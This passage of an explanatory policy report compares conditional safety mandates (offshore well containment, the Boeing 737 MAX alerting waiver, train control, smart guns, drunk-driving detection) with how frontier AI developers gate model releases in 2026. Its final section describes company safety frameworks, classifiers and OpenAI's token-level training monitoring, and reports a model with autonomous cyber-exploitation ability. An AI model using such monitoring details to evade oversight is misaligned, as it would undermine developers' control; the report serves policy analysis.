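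In 2016, BP estimated that the spill had cost it $61.6 billion. On these figures, the delay was worth its cost if it removed about a one-in-eight chance of another spill as expensive as Macondo. Deepwater drilling had a good safety record, so the chance of such a spill in those nine months was surely much lower. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from later years, when a cap kept ready in port could end a blowout in weeks instead of months. The benefit also depends on whether companies would have built the equipment if they had been allowed to keep drilling. The largest companies probably would have, after watching what happened to BP, but it is less clear that smaller ones would have joined a consortium so soon.

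### Tests and later rules

At first the regulator checked plans more thoroughly than practice. GAO found that reviewers used a one-page checklist with questions such as whether a plan dealt adequately with debris, but had no criteria for what was adequate. Officials had watched pressure and function tests of all the capping stacks in approved Gulf plans, but had no regular schedule for inspecting them. By the end of 2011 the department had held two unannounced drills that included a subsea blowout, so most operators had never been through such a drill. The campaign group Oceana gave progress on well containment an F in its *Offshore Drilling Report Card* (2012), which seems harsh given that the Gulf had gone from almost no ready equipment to several capping stacks.

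In the summer of 2012, the Marine Well Containment Company ran a more realistic test, lowering its capping stack to a simulated wellhead almost 7,000 feet down in the Gulf. The Helix group ran a similar exercise with Noble in 2013. Neither consortium's equipment appears to have been used in a real deepwater blowout.

Shell had a worse result in Alaska, where it needed its own containment system because there was little other equipment nearby. In September 2012, a test in calm water off Washington State badly damaged the system's containment dome. The government had allowed Shell to drill only the shallow upper parts of its wells until the system was ready, so Shell, which had already spent billions of dollars on its Arctic programme, gave up on reaching oil that year.

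BSEE turned the containment condition into a formal regulation in 2016, after public comment. The regulation requires access to capping and capture equipment, function tests of capping stacks every quarter, and pressure tests twice a year. BSEE now lists the original notice, *NTL 2010-N10* (2010), as expired, but the regulation continues the duty it described.

In 2019 the Trump administration kept the core containment requirement but loosened other parts of the 2016 rule. It let some operators test blowout preventers every 21 days instead of every 14, and it dropped a plan for BSEE to approve the outside organisations that check equipment. In 2023 BSEE tightened the rules for blowout preventers again. Companies must now send reports of equipment failures directly to BSEE and begin investigating the failures within 90 days instead of 120.

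## Cockpit alerts on the Boeing 737 MAX

The oil companies met the containment condition mostly with equipment they already knew how to build. The condition Congress set for new airliners in December 2020 looked even easier to meet, because every current Boeing airliner except the 737 already met it. Two years later Congress exempted the two unfinished 737 models that the condition would have kept out of service.

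Congress acted after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor misreported the plane's *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight-control software called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. The crews also faced a series of false warnings, which probably distracted them as they tried to keep control. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months.

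### Approving a design

A new airliner needs three kinds of approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*:

- A *type certificate* approves the design, after a review of the engineering data, inspections and tests.
- A production certificate allows the manufacturer to build the aircraft, once the FAA has reviewed its factories and quality checks.
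- An airworthiness certificate approves one finished aircraft. Every aircraft needs its own.

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer must first prove that its aircraft design is safe, much as a drug maker must before approval. But a manufacturer that modifies an old design can apply for an amended type certificate, and it then generally has to show only that the changes meet current rules. The FAA can also waive a rule if the manufacturer shows an equivalent level of safety. Boeing has kept updating the 737 in this way since the 1960s.

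The FAA also lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. The 2020 law kept that arrangement but made it illegal for the company to put undue pressure on those employees.

### What a modern alerting system does

When something fails in flight, a modern airliner's alerting system shows the crew what is wrong and how serious it is. The Columbian describes the system in Boeing's other jets, which ranks alerts by urgency and signals the most urgent through two senses at once, for example with a sound and a light. The system typically shows the pilots how to respond, and it lets them silence a distracting false warning.

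The 737 inherited many of its warnings from the original 1960s cockpit. They come from separate lights, horns and a shaking control column, and the pilots have to work out for themselves which problem to deal with first. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways 737 heard a horn that could mean either of two faults. It was warning of a cabin pressure problem, but they took it for the other fault. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people aboard died.

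In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to relax its alerting standard for the MAX. Boeing argued that 737s had flown more than 300 million hours, mostly without incident, and that it had fixed the alerting problems that might have confused the crews in the Helios crash and two others. It also cited an estimate that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion. The first two models, the MAX 8 and MAX 9, therefore entered service with the older system.

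### The provision and its grace period

The 2020 law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, ended such exemptions for future designs. U.S. Code's *Title 49* now contains the rule in section 44744. From December 27, 2022, the FAA "may not issue a type certificate for a transport category airplane", a class that includes nearly all airliners, unless the plane has an alerting system that at least:

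1. displays warnings, cautions and advisories and distinguishes among them, and
2. helps the crew to decide what to fix first and to respond to system failures.

The mandate applied to new designs from a set date. Airlines could keep flying the MAX 8 and MAX 9, and Boeing could keep building them.

As Congress first wrote the rule, the deadline applied to the date the FAA issued a certificate, regardless of when the manufacturer had applied. Boeing had already applied for certificates for a smaller model, the MAX 7, and a larger one, the MAX 10. It could sell both planes with the old alerts indefinitely if it received the certificates within two years, but would have to redesign the cockpit if it missed the deadline by even a week.

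A person who helped draft the law told reporters that the drafters intended to let the MAX through while making future designs comply, and that they expected the FAA to certify the MAX 10 before the grace period ended. The grace period was therefore an exemption that would expire if Boeing was late.

By March 2022 Boeing was clearly going to miss the deadline for the MAX 10, and one of its own employees saw "no way" of meeting it. The European regulator had complicated the work by insisting on a third source of angle-of-attack data. The deadline also put pressure on the FAA, a bad position for a regulator that had already approved the MAX once. An FAA safety engineer said the agency was taking people off other projects so that nobody could blame it for the delay.

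### The argument over the waiver

Boeing's main safety argument was that all the MAX models should have the same cockpit. Some airlines had ordered several models, so the same pilot could fly the MAX 9 one day and the MAX 10 the next, and misread an alert that worked differently. A shared cockpit also saves airlines the cost of separate training.

The commercial argument concerned orders and jobs. Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for the two models, and its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said in July 2022 that the company might scrap the MAX 10 if it had to meet the new standard, according to Trends MENA's *US Congress gives Boeing a reprieve on 737 Max cockpit changes*. Some aviation unions warned Congress that jobs were at risk.

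The union of American Airlines pilots opposed the exemption. It argued that modern alerts reduce shock and confusion when systems fail, and it rejected the claim that pilots would struggle to switch between cockpits (Godlewski, *Pilots Union Opposes Boeing 737 MAX Exemption*). Relatives of the crash victims and Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, also objected. The families accused Congress of putting Boeing's profits before safety (Godlewski, *Congress Gives Boeing Clearance for 737 Max Certification*).

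The argument for a common cockpit had some merit. The FAA engineer who complained about the rush also thought there might be a good case for an extension, partly because mixed cockpits could confuse pilots. But Boeing could make the same argument about every later version of the 737, and it becomes stronger with each plane sold under an exemption, because an airline with more old-style cockpits has more reason to want another one.

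The threat to cancel the MAX 10 is harder to judge. If the 2014 cost estimate still applied and Boeing spread it over 1,000 planes, it would come to about $10 million per plane. That is a lot even for an airliner, but the estimate came from a company that was asking for an exemption.

The engineer's other, better reason was that the MAX 10 would have software that calculates the angle of attack from other flight data, so one bad sensor would be much less likely to set off false alerts. This addresses what happened in the two MAX crashes, but it would not have helped the Helios crew, whose warning was genuine. A modern alerting system is meant to help with all kinds of failures, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

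The engineer also wanted the FAA to decide the matter through a formal public process, "not by lobbying behind the scenes". Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State, who chaired the committee that helped draft the law, said in March that she would give Boeing six more months if the FAA asked for them.

Congress instead attached a waiver to a $1.7 trillion spending bill. As Shepardson (2022) reported in *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver*, the text became public early on Tuesday, December 20, and the House gave the bill final approval that Friday. The bill became law on December 29, two days after the deadline.

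### What Congress asked for in return

The waiver has no end date and exempts any plane whose manufacturer applied for a certificate before December 27, 2020. It does not mention the MAX 7 or the MAX 10.

In return, Cantwell secured two changes for every MAX, including those already in service:

- **A synthetic angle-of-attack system.** This is the software planned for the MAX 10, which gives the plane a third reading to compare with those from its two physical sensors.
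- **A way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.** Pilots can use it to silence a false alarm.

The FAA may accept equivalent changes. Boeing has to pay for them.

Both deadlines run from the date the FAA certifies the MAX 10. After one year, the FAA can no longer issue an airworthiness certificate for a newly built MAX without the changes. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them.

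The statute requires only the two changes, which leave the rest of the old alerting system in place. This contradicts Niles's statement in *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* that Boeing would still have to update the alerting systems eventually.

These changes also cost Boeing less than it might seem. Niles notes that Canadian and European authorities were already requiring both, and Broderick reports in *Congress Clears 737-7, 737-10 For Approval, Adopts EASA-Backed Fleet Retrofits* that Boeing was adding them to the MAX 10 anyway. The head of Boeing's airliner business supported Cantwell's proposal. Congress added a legal deadline for American airlines and a rule about who would pay.

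### Certified at last

When Congress passed the waiver, Boeing expected the MAX 7 to be certified by 2023 and thought the MAX 10 could follow in late 2023 or early 2024. Both took far longer. The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after requiring a redesigned engine anti-ice system and updates to the flight-control software and crew alerts. The old anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

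The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on October 20, after nearly 1,000 test flights (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Ryan calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. That is true only of the law as amended, since the original would have required a modern alerting system.

Neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10 was carrying passengers in early December 2026. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* that people close to the matter expected Boeing to deliver the first MAX 7 to Southwest Airlines as soon as December 14, with commercial flights to begin in the spring. Vasile (2026) wrote in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* that MAX 10 deliveries should begin in 2027. By October, the MAX 10 had 1,555 orders.

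Congress had waived the condition to avoid a delay, but the FAA still took more than three and a half years after the waiver to certify either plane, for other reasons. Nobody knows whether Boeing could have built a compliant cockpit in that time, and it had little reason to try once the waiver had passed.

The late certificate also delayed the safety changes for planes already flying. Under Boeing's 2022 schedule, airlines would have had to finish the retrofits by late 2026 or early 2027. The deadline is now October 2029, and new planes can leave the factory without the changes until October 2027. Congress could have avoided these delays by setting fixed dates.

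Much of the retrofit work is still to come. In *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (December 2025), the FAA advised airlines to follow Boeing's existing instructions at the earliest suitable maintenance visit. It told them to expect the instructions for installing hardware, including a new cockpit panel, only after the MAX 10 was certified. In *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the FAA commits to checking that Boeing issues the instructions in time and that airlines retrofit their American-registered planes before the deadline.

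### Trains that stop themselves

Congress also changed a deadline for *positive train control*, but in that case it kept the condition. The system stops a train automatically if the engineer is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a stretch of track where people are working. In September 2008, a commuter train engineer who had been texting ran a red signal near Los Angeles, and the train hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress ordered railroads to have the system working by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

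Railroads had to equip thousands of locomotives and make different companies' equipment work together. In 2015 most were far from ready, and several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals rather than break the law. That October Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railroads could get up to two more years, but only if they had installed all their hardware, acquired the radio frequencies they needed and met other milestones. They also had to report their progress, and the Federal Railroad Administration could fine them for falling behind. In December 2020 the agency announced that the system was working on all of the nearly 58,000 miles of railroad that needed it.

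People died because of the extra five years. In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve near DuPont, Washington, at 78 miles an hour and derailed, killing three people. Federal investigators found that positive train control would have prevented the crash.

### Postponed or abandoned

Both the railroads and Boeing said they could not meet their deadlines and threatened to withdraw something the public wanted. The railroads still had to install the feature Congress had originally required, and could get the last two years of their extension only by showing that most of the work was done, but Boeing no longer had to install a modern alerting system in the two exempt models. Congress had gone further with the ignition interlock in 1974, when it forbade the regulator to require it.

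The effect of an extension also depended on how Congress wrote each deadline. The train deadline covered every locomotive and line in the programme, including those already in use, so extending it only made the public wait longer. The alerting deadline applied to new designs, and anything the FAA certified before it would never have to comply. Even the six-month extension that Cantwell offered would therefore have permanently exempted any model Boeing finished in that time, without bringing a modern alerting system any closer.

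The retrofit deadline of October 2029 is more like the one for trains, because it covers planes already in service. If airlines fall behind, Congress could give them more time and still require the changes. The original alerting condition still applies to any airliner whose manufacturer applied for a certificate on or after December 27, 2020, so it will cover Boeing's next new design.

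## Smart guns and drunk-driving detection

Two other American laws reverse the order of the cockpit alerting condition by letting the product stay on sale and delaying the safety requirement until the technology is ready. New Jersey passed one for handguns in 2002, and Congress passed the other for cars in 2021.

### New Jersey's trigger

A *personalised handgun*, or smart gun, fires only for its authorised user, identified by a fingerprint, for example, or a radio tag in a ring. It could prevent a child or thief who gets hold of the gun from firing it. The Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology's *Final Report* (2025), written for the Massachusetts legislature, counts 463 deaths from accidental shootings in 2023 and says that three-quarters of school shooters took a gun from a family member.

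Nobody sold such a handgun in 2002. The New Jersey Legislature's *CHAPTER 130* was meant to encourage manufacturers to develop one, and it worked in four steps:

1. Every six months, the state's attorney general reports whether personalised handguns are available. They count as available once one manufacturer has delivered one mass-produced model to a licensed dealer in any state.
2. About two years after reporting that they are available, the attorney general tells the State Police to list the approved models.
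3. The police have six months to draw up the list.
4. About six months after the list comes out, dealers may sell only personalised handguns and antiques.

New Jersey dealers would therefore have to stop selling ordinary handguns within about three years of the attorney general's finding, except to police officers, the armed forces and certain competitive shooters. To qualify as a smart gun, a handgun needed built-in technology that was hard to deactivate, and it had to be as reliable as an ordinary handgun. The attorney general would verify whether a gun met these requirements.

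This mandate had no fixed date, and it gave the industry a poor incentive. Unlike companies facing a gate, gun makers could keep selling ordinary handguns until someone produced a smart one, and the first company to succeed would end those sales for everyone, including itself.

### The Armatix pistol

The German company Armatix came closest to triggering the law. Its .22-calibre pistol, the iP1, worked only within 10 inches of a matching wristwatch. In early 2014 a California gun club was reported to be stocking it, but the club denied any connection with the pistol after gun owners reacted angrily. That spring Engage Armament, a shop in Rockville, Maryland, said it would sell the iP1. Andy Raymond, one of the shop's owners, received death threats and quickly dropped the plan.

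The New Jersey law caused much of the anger. A single delivery to a shop in Maryland could have started the law's countdown, even if no customer ever bought the gun. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) says that, as far as the board knows, Armatix never sold the pistol in the United States.

The iP1 would not have triggered New Jersey's law anyway, according to the *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (November 2014). The law required a gun that "may only be fired by an authorized or recognized user", but anyone could fire the iP1 while it was close enough to the watch. An attacker could grab the pistol and fire it while the owner was nearby, or take the watch as well. Because the design did not meet this requirement, the attorney general did not consider whether the pistol was reliable.

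That is a fair reading of the word "only", but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition, which lists radio tags among the acceptable technologies. A thief can take any tag a person can wear, so under that reading a gun that relied on one probably could not have passed.

The Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, had sued New Jersey for failing to comply with the law. It dropped those claims after the report, according to Courthouse News. Giffords' *Smart Guns in New Jersey* says the law existed from 2003 to 2019 but never took effect because the state never found a handgun that qualified.

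### A duty to stock one

In July 2019 the state replaced the mandate with a much milder law, the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019). A seven-member commission sets standards and keeps a roster of approved smart guns. Within 60 days after the commission adds the first gun to the roster, every gun shop must offer at least one approved model and take orders for the others. Shops can still sell ordinary handguns.

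The new definition is also looser. A gun now has to be "reasonably resistant" to being fired by anyone but its authorized user. The law also allows for a separate device that the user needs in order to fire it, so a pistol paired with a watch might qualify.

The commission has moved slowly. It began meeting only in 2022, according to NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. It adopted its standards in June 2023, and the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General said in *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023) that test methods and an application process would come next. In spring 2025 the commission was still working on the application process. No gun appears to have reached the roster since, so the shops' duty has not begun.

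Outside New Jersey, buyers finally have a choice. The Maryland board found three smart guns on sale in June 2026:

| Gun | What it recognises | Lowest listed price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint and face | $1,499 |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN code or Bluetooth signal | $995 |
| Free State Firearms Sentry | Radio tag in a ring | $1,895 |

Biofire's founder, Kai Kloepfer, told the Massachusetts commission that the company would not apply to join New Jersey's roster, because approval would force every gun shop in New Jersey to stock a smart gun and would turn dealers against Biofire (*Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer*, 2025).

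### Did the law hold smart guns back?

Kloepfer also argued that the 2002 law "froze" the field by antagonising gun owners and scaring off investors. He has an interest in saying so, since his customers are gun owners who dislike mandates. But he opposes a mandate even though it would also have helped his company. By his own account, it would give a monopoly to whichever small firm had a working product.

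The best evidence for his claim is the threats of 2014, when gun owners kept a smart gun out of a shop at least partly because of the law. The timing of the activity reported by the Maryland board also supports it. The board had almost nothing to report for years, and the recent activity began around the time New Jersey repealed the mandate.

The argument from timing is weak. Kloepfer started work on the technology in about 2012 and founded Biofire in 2016, both while the mandate was in force. The gun took more than seven years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, so it would probably have appeared in the mid-2020s with or without the repeal. Mobile phones also made fingerprint and face recognition cheap and familiar in those years.

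The behaviour of the large manufacturers also counts against the claim. Colt, Remington and FN all once said they were working on smart guns, and all seem to have stopped. If the New Jersey law had been the main obstacle, at least one large company should have returned after 2019, but by July 2026 none had announced plans to do so. They may still fear that a successful smart gun would lead to new mandates elsewhere, but there are simpler explanations.

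One problem with smart guns is cost. Kloepfer told the Massachusetts commission that a smart gun costs four times as much to make as an ordinary one. Another is reliability, since a gun bought for self-defence has to fire the moment its owner needs it. Lodestar recommends charging its pistol every day. Members of the Maryland board worried about dead batteries, failed electronics and hacking, and the board concluded that no smart gun had yet proved broadly reliable. Each model also suits only a few uses. Biofire's, for example, is meant for home defence and would be a poor choice for a police officer.

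Demand is harder to judge because none of the three companies has disclosed its sales, though Biofire says it has taken thousands of deposits from all 50 states.

The law probably drove some dealers and investors away from smart guns, but high prices and doubts about reliability would have kept the guns rare anyway. There is little evidence that the law helped, because no company is known to have developed a smart gun in response to it.

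The Massachusetts commission considered a mandate but instead recommended exempting smart guns from sales tax for five years. Even the member appointed by the gun industry's trade association voted for one version of the exemption.

The commission did recommend a mandate for another technology, *microstamping*, in which a gun stamps a tiny code on each cartridge case so that police can trace it. California already has a microstamping law, which also depends on availability. From January 2028, dealers there may not sell a semi-automatic pistol without microstamping, if the state's justice department has found the technology viable and the parts or guns available. The department found the technology viable in July 2025 and has until July 2027 to rule on availability.

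California's trigger is better designed than New Jersey's was because gun makers cannot stop the rule just by declining to build anything. The state can pay other companies to develop the parts, and a dealer or gunsmith can certify a pistol after a gunsmith has fitted the parts. Gun makers can still sue, and lawsuits have delayed an earlier California microstamping law since 2007.

### A standard that waits for a sensor

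The federal infrastructure law of November 15, 2021 ordered the Department of Transportation to issue a standard within three years requiring new passenger vehicles to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Carmakers would then have another two or three years to comply. Supporters call this part of the law the HALT Act, after the Abbas family of Michigan, five of whose members were killed in 2019 by a driver with almost four times the legal alcohol limit.

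A car could meet the requirement in two ways, or by combining them:

- It could monitor how the person drives, for example with a camera that follows eye movements, and identify someone who may be impaired.
- It could measure the driver's blood alcohol and react at the legal limit of 0.08 percent.

Either way, the detection has to be accurate and *passive*, meaning the driver doesn't have to do anything. Many states make convicted drunk drivers blow into a tube before their car will start. Those devices work, but they are not passive. NHTSA has been wary of asking anything similar of sober drivers since Congress banned its seat belt interlock in 1974.

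The law also lets the department take up to three more years, until November 2027, if it decides that no standard can yet meet the requirements of the 1966 safety act. In the meantime, it has to explain the delay to Congress every year.

NHTSA missed the deadline and sent Congress its first explanation, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, in December 2024. The agency's researchers had reviewed 331 technologies and found no commercial product that could identify an alcohol-impaired driver. NHTSA expected carmakers to be able to license a suitable breath sensor by the end of 2025.

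The sensor was not ready by then. NHTSA's second report, also titled *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), came out in February and said that little had changed. No car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit, and sensors were not yet precise, fast or reliable enough. The law requires the report to include an expected timeline, but the agency gave no dates in that section.

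NHTSA does not have a test procedure either. It needs one that gives consistent results, which the crash-test dummies of 1971 did not. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it needs cars with built-in sensors to develop the full test. No such cars are in production, and carmakers have no standard to build to.

It is also unclear what a car should do if it detects that its driver is drunk when it is already moving fast. Keeping a parked car from starting is fairly simple, but stopping a moving one in a traffic lane could cause the kind of crash the rule is meant to prevent.

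Some of the delay probably comes from NHTSA itself rather than from the sensors. Of the 22 rules that Congress ordered from the agency between 2012 and 2015, it had finished only six by 2022, all late. Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in early 2026.

### What 99.9 percent accuracy means

NHTSA's main argument is about how many errors a detection system would make. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency wrote that even a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes a year. It also wrote that no known technology came close to that accuracy.

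The agency's own figures imply a much larger number, because 0.1 percent of 227 billion is 227 million. Nearly all of these errors would be false alarms. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each was one trip, the calculation is:

- **False alarms:** 226.87 billion sober trips × 0.001 = about 227 million a year, or 620,000 a day.
- **Missed drunk drivers:** 127 million impaired trips × 0.001 = 127,000 a year.

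The system would stop almost 127 million impaired trips, but only 36 percent of its stops would be justified. A sober person who made 1,000 trips a year could expect about one false alarm a year.

A single accuracy figure hides a choice, however. Engineers can make a sensor less sensitive, so that it bothers fewer sober people and misses more drunk ones. The last row of this table shows an invented system of that kind:

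| Sober trips wrongly stopped | Impaired trips missed | False alarms a year | Missed impaired trips a year | Share of stops that are justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 127,000 | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 22.7 million | 12,700 | 85% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 | 227,000 | 63.5 million | 99.6% |

The last system is excellent by NHTSA's measure, with an overall accuracy of 99.97 percent, but it misses half of all drunk drivers. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the limit. If every car had the system and it prevented half of those deaths, it would still save around 6,000 people a year. It might save more, because very drunk drivers are the easiest to detect and the most dangerous.

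Nobody has shown that a real sensor can reach one false alarm in a million. NHTSA says the error rate is too high "around the legal limit", which suggests that a sensor set to react only at, say, twice the limit would make fewer mistakes. But the law requires a system that measures alcohol to react at the limit itself, so one with a higher threshold would probably have to qualify as a monitor of impaired driving instead.

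A second check before the car refused to move would also reduce false alarms. If the two checks were independent, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would fall to one in a million. They probably would not be fully independent, since whatever misled the sensor the first time might still be in the car.

### The argument in Congress

Safety groups say the technology already exists. Shortly before the February report, Stephanie Manning of Mothers Against Drunk Driving said her organisation had seen many kinds of technology that could solve the problem and that the missing step was deployment, according to Carrier Management. In a letter released by the Office of Debbie Dingell (2025), two of the mandate's backers in Congress asked NHTSA for a proper timeline, citing an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year.

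Manning and NHTSA are partly talking about different things. Prototypes exist, and so do breath testers that need the driver's cooperation, but NHTSA wants a finished product that needs no cooperation and is accurate at the legal limit. Safety groups have a good case that the agency could accept less than near-perfect accuracy, but they have not identified a product that meets the law as Congress wrote it.

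Carmakers have stressed the risk of false alarms. Their trade group told NHTSA in 2024 that an error rate of one in 10,000 trips could affect thousands of sober drivers a day. Based on NHTSA's count of trips, the number would be about 62,000 a day.

Most of the political opposition is to the claim that the law puts a "kill switch" in every car. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said this would let the government control people's cars. The law's definition covers only what the car itself detects and does, and gives no one outside the car any control. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* also rejected the claim in July 2026.

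Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky made a better argument, that the dashboard alone could act as judge and jury. He described a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then wrongly detects impairment. Such a false alarm could leave her stranded in dangerous conditions.

In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against Massie's attempt to defund the mandate. In July, McGreevy (2026) reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* that a bill by Representative Scott Perry, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, would repeal it. Another bill would keep the mandate and offer $45 million to whoever first deploys a consumer-ready system. This prize would give inventors the opposite incentive to New Jersey's trigger, because the first company to succeed would be better off.

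*KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that NHTSA had still not issued a regulation by late October. Even supporters expect no decision before 2027. The Insurance Institute plans to count impairment detection towards its top safety award by 2030, which may give carmakers a reason to install it sooner.

The missed deadline has led to few deaths so far, because even a standard issued on time would have reached the first new cars only in late 2026 or 2027. Most of the losses would come later, since old cars take decades to leave the road and each year of delay pushes the whole changeover back by a year. Over those decades, a year's delay forfeits about one full year of the eventual benefit, or roughly 10,000 lives if the Insurance Institute is right. But NHTSA is responsible for that loss only to the extent that a working system could have been ready sooner.

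## How frontier AI releases are gated in 2026

Neither American nor European law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier AI model. There is also no agreed test for showing that such a model is safe, whereas NHTSA can at least say what a drunk-driving sensor has to detect. The closest things to gates are rules that developers write for themselves and can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026 and OpenAI began to do in August.

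### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its if-then commitments matched levels of model ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Higher ASLs required stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment was a gate, although Anthropic itself verified whether it had met the conditions.

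The gate first mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections. These are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check both the user's request and the model's answer and block dangerous content. Anthropic was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold but added the protections as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) said the policy had led it to build better classifiers at a reasonable cost to the company.

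Anthropic expected the later levels to be much harder. It gave three reasons for rewriting the policy as version 3.0 on February 24, 2026:

- **Unclear tests.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
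- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels of ability. American politics had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

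Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic describes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public but not binding. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

In effect, Anthropic removed the gate for the levels where it would have mattered most. It argued that it could have kept the old structure only by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. That would have been worse, because outsiders would have trusted a gate that could not stop a release. But the promise to pause was meant for this situation, in which a dangerous model might arrive before its safeguards. Once Anthropic learned that some safeguards might be impossible, the old policy implied that it should expect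 to pause.

The best argument for the change is that a company pausing alone may just give the lead to rivals with weaker protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic can still hold a model back, but the roadmap's goals do not require it to.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework also lets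 OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it did, making Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

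According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and put its largest frontier run on hold while it investigated. It also began to monitor every token, or fragment of text, that its most capable models produced during certain kinds of training. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 percent to the computing required, so a ten-week training run would take about twelve weeks on the same number of chips.

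At the same time, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. The timing was awkward, since a model had just reached the framework's highest level for the first time. But OpenAI had also accepted a delay and sacrificed computing power.

Of the three, Google DeepMind has the most explicit written gate. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is built around levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) calls these Critical Capability Levels and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches them. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body has approved a *safety case*, a structured argument that the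 model is safe enough.

Google DeepMind still verifies its own work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found the April version of the framework better than the last one but its governance section thin. The analysis also noted that the framework relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
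| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels, with the later ones largely undefined | High and Critical | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels |
| Main safeguards | Classifiers and security for model weights | Protection against misuse at High, plus controls during development at Critical | Security and limits on misuse |
| Who decides | Anthropic, with outside review of some Risk Reports | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight by a board committee | An internal governance body |
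| If safeguards are missing | A promise to pause until 2026, now mostly public goals | No deployment at High, and no unprotected development at Critical | No broad deployment without an approved safety case |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, covers 12 company policies. Eight included conditions for halting development, while those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not. The count appears to predate Anthropic's 2026 revision.

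### The model OpenAI shelved

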